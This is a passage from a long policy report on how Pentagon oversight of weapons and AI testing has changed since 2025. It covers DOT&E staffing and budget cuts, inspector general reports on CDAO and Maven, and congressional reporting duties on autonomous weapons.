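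It remains unclear how many programs left DOT&E's oversight because the office no longer had the staff to monitor them. The lawmakers already had GAO's audit when they asked Hegseth in August what part the cuts had played, what criteria DOT&E used, and whether the services or arms companies had helped choose which programs to remove.

DOT&E also has a gap in its coverage of the "middle tier of acquisition", a procedure for developing and fielding weapons quickly. In February 2026 its list included 15 of about 110 such programs, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid some testing. The law doesn't explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programs, so an order to drop "non-statutory" functions puts that work at particular risk. Without a count from before 2025,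 these figures don't show whether the gap has grown.

### What happened to the work

DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 lists 24 approved test strategies, 65 approved test plans and 47 published reports. In fiscal 2025, approvals rose to 28 strategies and 87 plans, while published reports fell to 43. These figures are some evidence that the staff cuts did not sharply reduce output, but nearly eight months of fiscal 2025 had passed before Hegseth signed his order. Fiscal 2026 will be the first full year with the smaller staff. The number of approvals is also a poor measure of how closely DOT&E scrutinizes testing.

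Both what the staff did and what they told GAO show signs of strain. In August 2025 another Pentagon organisation tested the cyber defenses of the department's Microsoft office software, and DOT&E could not observe the test "due to staffing shortages", according to its annual report. This is a documented case of lost capacity reducing the office's work, though the test went ahead and did not involve a weapon.

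Action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses ended, just as they were taking over the work of colleagues who had left.

The office lost seniority as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals, which helped them when they had to tell a general that a test was inadequate. Lower-grade action officers took over those duties in addition to their own. DOT&E still has the same legal powers, but its staff may now find it harder to get the military services to listen.

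### A risk, but no confirmed defect

The most quoted line from GAO's audit is that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. GAO's summary attributes this warning to the action officers, who know the work directly but also have an interest in a larger office. Warren's letter and some news reports attribute it to GAO itself. GAO said more cautiously that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". It also acknowledged that the office had streamlined some processes, and it made no formal recommendations.

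GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a defect the old office would have caught. Supporters of the cuts can reasonably cite this, but it is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because GAO finished its audit 13 months after the order and weapons often take years to get from testing to the field. An office with fewer testers will also find fewer faults, so the lack of evidence is partly a result of the cuts.

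The audit therefore provides strong evidence about the office's capacity, modest evidence about its activity and almost none about effect. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge of the office in May 2025, wrote in the annual report that it had "maintained its objectivity and independence". That could well be true of a smaller office, but it doesn't address the complaint that too few people are left to do the work.

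### How much of this concerns AI

GAO's staffing table and summary do not separate AI from other technology, so they do not show how many of the lost posts involved testing AI, or whether any of the remaining 45 is for an AI specialist. The abolition of the emerging technologies directorate is the best evidence of a specific loss. Its staff may have moved to other parts of the office, but it had only 30 posts in June 2025, which left little room for them.

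The requirements of the 2024 manual apply to AI systems whether or not they are on the oversight list. But the manual gives DOT&E the power to approve exceptions and review test plans only for systems on the list. If an AI system is not on the list, the service must still keep a hidden set of test data, but DOT&E does not have to check that it has done so.

The gap for generative AI is also harder to close now. Before DOT&E can extend the manual to chatbots and agents, it needs research on how to test them in realistic conditions, and the directorate that sponsored such research no longer exists. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its workforce seven months after the order. The reorganisation also left DOT&E staff with fewer secure rooms for work on classified programs, which are the hardest for outsiders to check. This may matter for autonomous weapons in particular.

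Other offices have kept producing guidance. The research and engineering office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and the Department of Defense (2025) published a second guidebook, on autonomous systems, that September. The guidebooks are evidence of continuity and give some support to the view that DOT&E's work overlapped with other offices' work. But guidebooks are generally optional, and these two cover developmental testing, so they don't replace DOT&E's independent judgment of how a system performs in realistic conditions.

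DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025, dated March 2026, adds little about AI. It has no chapter on AI, Maven or GenAI.mil, and none that judges whether a particular AI targeting tool works. It does have a chapter on modernising the Navy's Aegis system, but Aegis long predates machine learning. In the introduction and the pages on resources, DOT&E discusses AI mainly as something testers need to prepare for. The office considers itself short of AI skills. It calls for more expertise in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI systems, and for a simulated test range for autonomous ones. DOT&E also completed a report for a Senate committee about testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

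On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and its current oversight list requires a department access card, according to POGO. The Pentagon called the removal a "proactive measure" to protect operations. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the office's new director, Amy Henninger, ordered it on the grounds that adversaries could use AI to search the reports for weaknesses. The concern is plausible, although the reports were unclassified and many had been public for years.

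In mid-August, anyone who knew the web addresses could still open the old files, and POGO has archived them, so the baseline for comparison is preserved. The fiscal 2026 report should show what the smaller office accomplished in a full year, but it may be available only to Congress and people with an access card.

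## Budget documents and workforce records

Hegseth expected his cuts at DOT&E to save more than $300 million a year. Outsiders can check that against the budget, which the Pentagon publishes in far more detail than its weapons reviews or test results. The budget also shows roughly how much the Pentagon wants to spend on AI and autonomous weapons. It is less useful for estimating what AI safeguards cost, because most have no separate budget line.

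### How to read the budget

The Department of War's *Overview* of its fiscal 2027 request directs readers to a public website with the budget documents for this and earlier years. Readers interested in research and testing can start with the R-1, a table of every line in the research budget. Each line is a "program element" with its own code. DOT&E's main line is 0605118OTE, and the letters at the end identify the office that manages the money. The R-1 gives only names and amounts, so readers need the justification books to find out what the money is for. In these books, each office describes its recent work, its plans and any money it has moved between lines.

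A budget figure can refer to any of five stages:

| Stage | What it means | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The president has asked Congress for the money | The R-1 and justification books |
| Appropriated | Congress has provided it by law | The appropriations act, and the next year's R-1 |
| Apportioned | The White House budget office (OMB) has released it to the Pentagon | OMB's published records |
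| Obligated | The Pentagon has signed a contract or otherwise committed itself to pay | Contract announcements and federal spending databases |
| Spent | The government has paid | Treasury reports, mostly for whole accounts |

The R-1 labels its figures for the last completed year "actuals", but they measure authority to commit money, not money spent. OMB's apportionment record *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide* shows that the Pentagon can make new commitments with fiscal 2026 money through fiscal 2027.

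Officials can also move money after Congress has appropriated it. The Department of War's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) sets the baseline for tracking these transfers. Larger transfers generally need approval from Congress, and guidance published by the Senate Appropriations Committee put the threshold at $15 million for fiscal 2026. A small safeguard office costs much less than that, so officials could probably move its money without a formal request.

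### DOT&E's budget over three years

Fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, four months after Hegseth's order. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), except for the adjusted total:

| Line | 2025 actual | 2026 appropriated | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Test and Evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live Fire Test and Evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
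| Operational Test Activities and Analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| **DOT&E's account** | **348.7** | **336.1** | **112.4** |
| Live Fire Testing (new, outside the account) | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Weaponeering Code Sustainment (new, outside the account) | 0 | 0 | 23.1 |
| **Adjusted total** | **348.7** | **336.1** | **144.5** |

A reader can easily mistake a transfer between budget lines for a cut. Biden's Pentagon had planned $182.2 million for DOT&E's first line in fiscal 2025 but requested only $136.2 million, 25 percent less. *Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense* (2024), the Department of Defense's justification book, shows that officials had moved the whole difference to DOT&E's other two lines.

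The Pentagon requested $133.5 million for the same line for fiscal 2026, according to *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a page in HigherGov's commercial budget database. Congress appropriated $18 million more. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $101.4 million, a third less than Congress had appropriated for 2026 and 26 percent less than the $137.8 million that the Pentagon under Biden had planned for 2027 in March 2024.

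The real fall may be larger, because the Pentagon requested nothing for Operational Test Activities and Analyses in 2027. If that work has moved into the main line, a fair comparison adds the two lines together for 2026, which gives $228.0 million and a fall of 56 percent. The money that officials moved in fiscal 2025 was partly for ways to test AI and autonomous systems, and almost all of it went to Operational Test Activities and Analyses. Observers can check the fiscal 2027 justification book for what became of that work.

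Two new lines outside DOT&E's account require a correction in the other direction. "Live Fire Testing" has the same number as DOT&E's live fire line, 0605131, but with the suffix for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That suggests a transfer, although the R-1 doesn't label it as one. "Weaponeering", which means working out which munition will do the intended damage to a target, is probably a transfer too. With both lines included, the 2027 request is 59 percent below the 2025 figure instead of 68 percent, but DOT&E may no longer control that money.

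The $300 million saving has not appeared so far. Congress cut the account by only $12.6 million for fiscal 2026, and even the 2027 request is just $204 million below the 2025 level after the adjustment. Salaries seem to come from another account, because the 2024 budget book lists research support, travel and technical services but no civil service pay. In any case, salaries are too small to explain the gap.

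### Looking for AI safeguards

None of the department-wide lines in the R-1 is named for responsible AI, AI assurance or AI testing. The R-1 doesn't give a total for AI and autonomy either, so outsiders have to build one. This partial count covers department-wide lines whose names or descriptions mention AI, autonomy or unmanned systems, with three testing budgets below it for comparison (in millions of dollars, rounded):

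| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO's named lines | 350 | 14 | 11 |
| Alpha-1 | 49 | 646 | 1,470 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 0 | 226 | 54,600 |
| Unmanned System Common Development | 9 | 1,012 | 37 |
| **AI and autonomy, partial total** | **407** | **1,898** | **56,117** |
| Test and evaluation science and technology | 305 | 1,674 | 3,834 |
| Developmental test and evaluation | 36 | 37 | 35 |
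| DOT&E's account | 349 | 336 | 112 |

The 97 percent drop in CDAO's named lines is almost certainly relabelling. As those lines shrank, Alpha-1 grew from $49 million to $646 million, and a new software line called Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities appeared with $387 million. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* describes Alpha-1 as a program to speed up the adoption of AI and autonomy with shared, reusable tools. Any money for CDAO's responsible AI toolkit may now be in a line like this one. Similarly, the Army had three lines named for AI and machine learning research, worth $68 million in fiscal 2026. It requested nothing for them in 2027, but it is very unlikely to have given up AI research.

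The largest figure in the table, $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, calls for the most caution because about 98 percent of it is "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to provide in a separate law outside the yearly appropriations acts. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the Pentagon's whole mandatory request at $350 billion. In an earlier 2026 version, the Service noted that Congress had not yet passed even the ordinary defense appropriations for 2027.

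Comparisons between testing and AI spending depend heavily on whether the mandatory money is counted. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon had 75 cents for test technology for every dollar in the AI and autonomy lines. Under the full 2027 request it would have 7 cents, even though the test technology budget would be more than twelve times as large as in 2025. Without the mandatory money, it would have $1.93. A critic and a defender could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same table. The test technology budget also pays for testing all kinds of weapons, so neither ratio isolates spending on AI testing. DOT&E's account falls relative to AI and autonomy spending with or without the mandatory money, from 86 cents per dollar to 6 cents or less.

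### Where the rest of the money is

Much of the money for testing AI is in the budgets of the programs that build it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 government purchases of AI, four of them at the Pentagon. One of the four, the Army's Project Linchpin, is setting up shared AI infrastructure and has a separate contract for testing services. Officials at Maven, the targeting software project, gave several companies small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. An outsider who searched the R-1 budget document for "test" would not find the Linchpin testing contract or the Maven contracts.

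Funding a program doesn't ensure that anyone can judge the results. The Pentagon first paid for Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the software quickly. Officials later realised they couldn't hold companies to their weekly deliveries, and they told GAO they were adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. In September 2025, more than three years after the 2022 plan called for a toolkit for AI buyers, the Pentagon was still developing it. The toolkit is meant to include standard contract clauses on testing and monitoring.

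GAO also found that the Pentagon had no systematic way to collect lessons from its AI purchases. GAO recommended requiring one, and the Pentagon agreed.

Spending totals are a poor measure of how much AI the military uses because prices vary so much. One company proposed targeting software for the Army's new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees, and the Army rejected the proposal. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a $200 million ceiling. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay, though news stories can make it look like a payment.

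Another large part of the budget is classified. The R-1 combines classified programs into a few lines with no description, which total $35.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $58.7 billion in the 2027 request. That is an increase of two thirds, although the classified share of the research budget would fall from 25 to 17 percent. Some of this money presumably pays for AI weapons and for testing them, but outsiders can't tell how much.

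### An AI workforce that the Pentagon could not count

Officials at every agency in GAO's purchasing audit said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. The size of the Pentagon's shortage is unknown. GAO found in December 2023 that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. The department had defined AI "work roles", which are sets of tasks and the skills they need, but had not made anyone responsible for labeling jobs with these roles in its personnel databases.

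The Pentagon only partly agreed. DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce* reports that officials accused GAO of confusing work roles with occupational series, the job categories used across the federal government. GAO rejected this and noted that the Pentagon had not explained the supposed confusion. The distinction matters to anyone who uses personnel data, because someone in the "computer scientist" job category may test targeting software or maintain a payroll system, and only the work role would show which.

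GAO still listed its two recommendations on this as open in September 2025. The Pentagon's own deadline for labelling the jobs was September 2026, and there is apparently no public sign that the Pentagon met it. The Pentagon had planned to finish the guidance on who is responsible for them by March 2027. It has made some progress on a third recommendation, to bring its personnel plans into line with its AI strategy, but the plans still use terms such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce" that include AI specialists without separating them from others.

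Without a count, officials can't show that they kept the AI specialists they needed, just as critics can't show how many have left.

### The loss of a tenth of the civilian workforce

According to GAO's May 2026 audit, the department lost 9.9 percent of its civilian staff over 2025. More than half of the loss came in September, when most of the deferred resignations took effect.

GAO examined earlier cuts at 14 organisations, and only the Missile Defense Agency could document that it had analysed all seven effects listed in the law. So the Pentagon's analysis of such cuts was already weak under Biden.

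In 2025 the cuts were larger and the deadlines shorter. Hegseth had ordered that exemptions from the Pentagon's own resignation program be rare, so some organisations asked for fewer. The agency that audits defense contracts had exempted its auditors from an earlier, government-wide program, but didn't ask to do so again because auditors make up too much of its workforce for the exemption to count as rare. A testing office would face the same difficulty, since nearly all its staff do the work that needs protecting.

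Some organisations, including the Navy and the Air Force, told GAO that they had to abolish a post for every application to the government-wide program, even for applications they rejected. Officials at other organisations counted only approved applications. The number of authorised posts can therefore fall by more than the number of people, so it matters whether a claim refers to posts or people.

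Congress has since required an analysis for any cut of 50 or more civilians outside the normal budget process. The requirement would probably cover a cut as large as the one at DOT&E, but the Responsible AI Division could lose its whole staff without reaching the threshold.

### Other personnel records

The budget includes public tables, called OP-8 exhibits, that show planned civilian staffing for 40 Pentagon organisations in full-time equivalents (one person working full time for a year). The tables contain errors. GAO dropped three organisations from its selection because their apparent cuts were mistakes or quirks of reporting. The Joint Staff's exhibit showed a 9.8 percent cut for fiscal 2025, but officials said they had asked for too many staff the year before and that actual staffing had grown. The tables leave out intelligence agencies, whose staffing is classified, and most safeguard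 offices are too small to stand out in them.

Federal personnel data are more current. According to GAO, the Office of Personnel Management launched a public workforce website in January 2026 and added a tool for building custom tables in May. An outsider could use the data to check whether the Pentagon has lost computer scientists faster than other staff. That would be useful indirect evidence, although the data would leave out contractors and military personnel, who also do much of the testing.

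Organization charts show who reports to whom and whether an office still exists. They would reveal a move like CDAO's in August 2025, but not how many people work in an office. Job postings describe duties and skills, which the other records lack. During the hiring freeze, most new hires needed an exemption, so a posting for an AI test engineer would have been fairly good evidence that someone had argued for the position, though not that anyone filled it. A lack of postings is weaker evidence, since an office can also borrow staff or use contractors.

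### Which claims these records support

The budget strongly supports one claim of erosion, that the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut funding for independent test oversight by more than half. This holds even after the adjustment for apparent transfers. The cut would reduce the capacity for oversight, but Congress may reject it, as it rejected a smaller cut to DOT&E's main line the year before.

Budget documents also give some support to officials who say the Pentagon is investing in testing. The request for test technology is far larger than in 2025, and a separate line for major test facilities would grow from $804 million to $1.15 billion. Neither line is specific to AI. Better ranges and instruments make realistic tests possible, and DOT&E has asked for some of them, but independent staff are still needed to judge whether a test was adequate.

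Outside observers can't tell whether the Pentagon spends more or less on AI safeguards than it did in January 2025, because they can't identify that spending in the records. The staffing data support the claim that the department lost a tenth of its civilians without consistently analysing the effects, but they don't establish that AI specialists left at the same rate. The next R-1, for fiscal 2028, should show how much of the 2027 DOT&E request Congress accepted.

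## Inspector general reports, public and classified

The Pentagon's inspector general can check from the inside whether offices do the work they are funded to do, which budget and personnel tables don't show. The office has about 1,800 staff worldwide and has used both "DoD Office of Inspector General" and "DoW Office of Inspector General" since the department adopted its second name. Most of its public work on AI concerns policies and management, and its report on the targeting software Maven is classified.

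### What the inspector general can do

The inspector general works within the department, unlike reporters and GAO's auditors. The office can issue subpoenas, investigate individual officials and take complaints from employees, whom the law protects against retaliation. Platte Moring, the inspector general since December 2025, described these powers in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Platte B. Moring III*. Moring also wrote that officials can't withhold a record from the office by claiming attorney-client privilege.

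The Secretary can stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. A review of targeting software could involve all of these, so this power matters more for military AI than for most subjects. Congress would find out if a Secretary used it, but the public might not.

### From announcement to follow-up

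An inspector general project normally begins with a public memo that states its objective and the offices it will visit, but the objective can change. In 2024 the inspector general set out to examine how CDAO makes AI policy and how it buys and develops AI products, then dropped the question about products after finding how much of the policy was unfinished. An announcement is therefore weak evidence that the inspector general examined everything in it. Some projects end without findings, and some have classified objectives, including the "Evaluation of a Classified Program" that the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) announced on 8 June.

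The evaluators send a draft to the responsible officials for comment and usually print the replies in the final report. Moring told senators that such consultation should only correct clear errors of fact or law. The Secretary receives the report three days before it goes online.

Three of the office's recent evaluations took between 10 and 19 months from start to publication. In one of them, the evaluators finished their work in September 2025 but published in May 2026, partly because the replies took until January. The fieldwork dates, which are usually in an appendix, are therefore a better guide than the publication date to which administration a finding describes.

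Most reports end with recommendations, and the office then tracks what happens to them. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *What are recommendations?* explains the labels it uses:

| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open and unresolved | Officials have not agreed to do enough |
| Open and resolved | Officials have agreed to act but have not finished |
| Closed | Officials have done enough to meet the recommendation's intent and have sent proof |

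"Resolved" is the label most likely to mislead, because it can describe a problem that nobody has started to fix. "Closed" is much stronger evidence of a fix, but as with GAO's closures, the proof may be only a document. The office's online tracker leaves out closed recommendations, so anyone checking how often the Pentagon follows the office's advice has to look up each report separately.

### The November 2024 report on CDAO

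Report DODIG-2025-039, which the DoD Office of Inspector General published on 14 November 2024, is the best public account of the state of the Pentagon's AI policy shortly before Trump returned. The evaluators found three documents overdue or unfinished in June 2024:

- **An implementation plan** for the Pentagon's 2023 strategy on data and AI. CDAO had a draft.
- **A charter** setting out CDAO's duties and authority. The Deputy Secretary had ordered it by 1 June 2022, and two years later it was also a draft.
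- **An instruction** with detailed rules to accompany the charter. This was a draft too.

CDAO officials said the plan was late because the strategy had taken longer than expected. Officials blamed the charter's delay on the number of offices they had to consult and on a staff shortage in the administrative office that publishes policy.

The delay caused problems. CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about which of them was responsible for "digital infrastructure", because nobody had settled what the term covered. The evaluators also found more than 60 directives, memos and other official documents that still assigned duties to CDAO's four predecessors. The draft charter and instruction would have cancelled or absorbed only six. An outsider who looked up who was responsible for an AI task in 2024 could therefore have found the name of an office that no longer existed.

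CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It objected that it already had guidance for carrying out the strategy and had emailed that guidance to officials across the department in March 2023. The strategy came out eight months after that date, so the correct date is probably March 2024. CDAO conceded that the inspector general had a credible case that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefit of AI.

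The inspector general closed the first recommendation, on the implementation plan, before publication because CDAO had submitted the finished guidance. The second, on the charter and the instruction, was "resolved" but still open. The Pentagon published the charter a few days after the report. In December 2024 Federal News Network reported that the instruction was still a draft and that the inspector general's staff expected it "shortly". But in June 2026 the office listed DODIG-2025-039 among the reports with open recommendations, which must have been a reference to the second one. After 18 months, either the instruction had still not been issued or nobody had shown the inspector general that it met the recommendation.

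The one recommendation still open from GAO's 2022 audit, on who is responsible for what, appears to depend on much the same paperwork, so counting the two watchdogs' open recommendations as separate failures probably counts the same failure twice.

As a baseline, the report mainly helps defenders of the current administration. Under Biden, the Pentagon's central AI policies were late and its lines of responsibility were unclear, so the same complaints in 2026 don't show a decline. On paper, the position is slightly better than in June 2024 because the implementation plan is finished and a charter exists, though officials have been revising the charter since CDAO moved in August 2025.

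The report is much less useful as a baseline for safeguards. The evaluators worried that the Pentagon was too disorganised to benefit from AI, not that its AI was unsafe. They did not test a system, count reviews or ask how many people worked on responsible AI, so the report doesn't provide the baseline that GAO's staffing figure lacks.

### A written plan tested against practice

The inspector general's evaluation of the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm shows how a watchdog can test a written plan against what people did, though the evaluation is not about AI. The plan, dated August 2022, contains 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. For report DOWIG-2026-084, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) asked each responsible part of the department for documents proving its progress, made two site visits and spoke to nine outside groups, including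 Human Rights Watch. The evaluators rated every objective twice, first on evidence up to February 2025 and again on evidence from the following months.

In the first rating, all 11 objectives were mostly or partly complete. (The main text lists seven as mostly complete and four as partly complete, while the appendix lists six and five.) In the second, all were at risk. In February 2025, two senior officials had proposed abolishing or shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires the Pentagon to run for this work. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but many offices acted as if he had. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, and commands moved staff to other jobs. The center confirms in its own annual report (Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, 2026) that it lost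 about two thirds of its roughly 40 people.

Since January 2025, the Pentagon's capacity to carry out its instruction on civilian harm has shrunk without any public order, though the instruction remained policy throughout. This documented case shows that the Pentagon can lose the capacity to carry out a rule that is still in force, but not that this has happened to the senior review of autonomous weapons.

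The ratings make the reversal look somewhat sharper than it was. An objective could count as "mostly complete" when much of the work was only on schedule, but it became "at risk" if a single organisation had stopped working on it. The evidence about meetings, money and staff is more solid. The evaluators also found older faults. For example, the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and even then it often named nobody more specific than "combatant commands".

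Even the inspector general had trouble getting access. Policy officials refused to let the evaluators watch a steering committee meeting or use the software that tracked the plan. The Joint Staff later insisted that it had verified the commands' progress reports, but the evaluators couldn't check this without access to the software. Policy officials refused these requests in an unclassified evaluation, so they could presumably refuse similar ones in an evaluation of AI.

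Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, replied that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed the official the law calls for and the center still had full-time staff. He therefore saw no need for the compliance plan the inspector general had recommended. The evaluators answered that the official must also oversee compliance and that the center has specific tasks to perform, and they marked both of their recommendations unresolved. A former head of harm assessments at the center thought the report far too mild and called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

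### The classified report on Maven

The inspector general's closest report to AI on the battlefield is DODIG-2026-055, on Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and drone imagery for the military, took over the imagery side of Maven in December 2022, and CDAO took the rest. In September 2024 the inspector general announced a joint evaluation with NGA's own watchdog (DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement*, 2024). They issued the report on 10 February 2026. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists it with a notice that it is classified and that "no redacted version is available". A government website for inspector general reports shows one open recommendation from it, whose text is also classified (DoW Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*).

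The NGA Office of Inspector General has to report to Congress twice a year, and its unclassified *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the six months to March 2026, summarizes the findings. The evaluators found that NGA had made "significant progress" in building Maven into its work and had fielded it in line with department policies, but had no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities to develop first, or for standardizing and maintaining them. They recommended that NGA create one, with milestones and a way for users to submit requests. This is presumably the recommendation whose text the Pentagon's inspector general treats as classified.

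The finding that NGA followed policy is fair evidence in the Pentagon's favor because it comes from evaluators with access to classified records, which few other public statements about Maven can match. But the summary doesn't list the policies, and Directive 3000.09 is unlikely to be among them, since it excludes software that isn't part of a weapon. The evaluators examined how well NGA had adopted Maven, not CDAO's share of the program. The classified text may cover how often the software misidentifies objects and how carefully analysts check its proposals, or the evaluators may not have looked at either question. They also finished too early to say much about Maven's use in the war with Iran.

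The lack of a standard process for choosing and maintaining features is a real management weakness. Different users could end up with different versions, which would make errors harder to trace. The finding does not show that any such error occurred. It also does not support the erosion claim, because there is no public finding from before 2025 to compare it with.

NGA's inspector general started work in March 2026 on a "Management Alert for NGA's Support to the Targeting Enterprise". Inspectors general use such alerts to raise a concern without waiting for a full evaluation. This alert's background and objective are classified, so it could be about Maven or something unrelated to AI. Members of Congress can still request it by title.

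### What the June 2026 follow-up will check

On 29 June 2026 the inspector general announced a project to establish what has become of its earlier AI recommendations. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) covers five reports:

- a classified one from 2023 on how defense intelligence agencies use software that processes human language
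- the November 2024 report on CDAO
- two advisories on quantum technology, from September 2025 and January 2026
- the classified Maven report.

The scope is narrower than the title suggests. The evaluators will check whether officials have done what they were told, so they will look for the missing CDAO instruction and NGA's new process. They don't plan to test AI systems or examine senior reviews, although the memo allows them to revise the objective. Because two of the five reports are classified, some of the findings may be too.

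As of 14 September 2026, the follow-up was not on the DoW Office of Inspector General's (2026) list of published reports. If the follow-up takes as long as the quickest of the three recent evaluations, it will appear in spring 2027.

By then the evaluators may have trouble matching recommendations to offices. According to *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), on the trade blog Soldier Systems Daily, the Pentagon renamed CDAO on 18 November 2026. If so, the documents that still named CDAO's predecessors in 2024 are now two names out of date, unless someone has updated them.

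### Is the inspector general still independent?

Trump removed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, in his first week back in office. Steven Stebbins then ran the office as acting inspector general until Moring, Trump's nominee, took over on 22 December. Moring had been a deputy general counsel at the Pentagon in 2019 and 2020, during Trump's first term. The Pentagon had earlier gone almost seven years without a confirmed inspector general before the Senate confirmed Storch in 2022, as Defense News (2022) reported.

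The removal is a good reason to worry, because an inspector general who has seen a predecessor fired may choose safer subjects. Another is Moring's written answer when senators asked what would happen if Moring's legal judgment differed from the president's. Moring promised to comply with a February 2025 executive order that bars executive branch employees from advancing, as the government's position, a reading of the law that contradicts the president or the attorney general. If either of them said the Pentagon was meeting a legal duty on autonomous weapons, Moring would apparently not contradict them.

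The office's reports since the removal are more reassuring. In December 2025, still under Stebbins, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that Hegseth had risked exposing sensitive information by sending details of upcoming air strikes over the messaging app Signal. In the civilian harm report, published under Moring, the office openly rejected Colby's reading of the law. The executive order did not prevent this, because Colby is neither the president nor the attorney general, but an office that wanted to please the administration could have accepted his reading and closed the matter.

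On AI, the office kept working:

| Date | Work on AI | In charge |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Report on language software (classified) | Storch |
| September 2024 | Maven evaluation announced | Storch |
| November 2024 | Report on CDAO | Storch |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of AI in medical screening of recruits announced | Stebbins |
| February 2026 | Maven report (classified) | Moring |
| 2026 | Audit of Advana, CDAO's data platform | Moring |
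| June 2026 | Follow-up on earlier recommendations announced | Moring |

The list is incomplete. It omits, for example, a joint evaluation of how the National Security Agency uses AI to analyse intercepted communications, which Defense Daily reported in *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML*. But it is enough to show that the inspector general continued to examine AI after January 2025. The office's choice of subjects may have shifted. It planned its Maven work while Storch was in charge, and the projects announced since then concern recruits' medical records and old recommendations. With so few projects, that difference could easily be chance. None of the work in the table, under Storch or later, examines the senior review.

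The Pentagon's replies to the inspector general may have changed more than the reports themselves. In 2024 CDAO complained but submitted the document the inspector general wanted. In the 2026 audit of Advana, which collects data from hundreds of systems for the department's leaders, auditors found that 78 of 387 non-financial systems had been connected without a data-sharing agreement. They made 12 recommendations, and the official who replied for CDAO rejected 10, MeriTalk reported. CDAO officials blamed the faults partly on high turnover and understaffing, which fits what they told GAO about the Responsible AI Division. Two audits on different subjects can't establish a trend, and CDAO may have had good technical reasons to refuse. The inspector general can't order anyone to act, so a report has little effect if officials reject it and neither the Secretary nor Congress insists that they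 comply.

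## What Congress is told and what becomes public

The inspector general can only make recommendations, but Congress can require the Pentagon by law to hand over information. Each of the last three annual defense acts requires the Pentagon to give Congress information about autonomous weapons. Outsiders seldom see what the Pentagon provides, but they can find out what it must provide and when, and sometimes whether it has done so.

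### Three standing duties

The Congressional Research Service lists all three in its primer. The Pentagon must give the information to the "congressional defense committees", the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Law | What the Pentagon must provide | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act, section 251 | A briefing on any change to Directive 3000.09 and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change | A briefing, with no rule on classification |
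| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | 31 December 2025, then yearly until the end of 2029 | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | Written notice of any waiver under the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | 30 days after the waiver | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |

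Congress was asking for this information before Trump returned, when officials were already "tight-lipped" about specific weapons, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported.

The yearly report would be the most useful of the three to outsiders. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, a copy of the law, shows that officials must provide four lists of lethal autonomous weapons: those approved for use, those given a waiver from senior review, those still under review, and those that reviewers did not approve. The last list would be rare evidence that the reviews have an effect, because it would name weapons they had held back. The list of approvals must include dates, so it could also provide the baseline missing from the argument about senior reviews.

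The lists have gaps, though. The Secretary decides what period the first report covers, so a short list might only reflect a short period. The lists can omit targeting software such as Maven and weapons that are exempt from senior review. Although the law's title includes "deployment," officials don't have to say where troops have deployed a weapon.

A year later Congress extended the lists to legal reviews, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* records. The committees should now also learn whether anyone has waived a legal review, although Directive 3000.09 doesn't allow such waivers.

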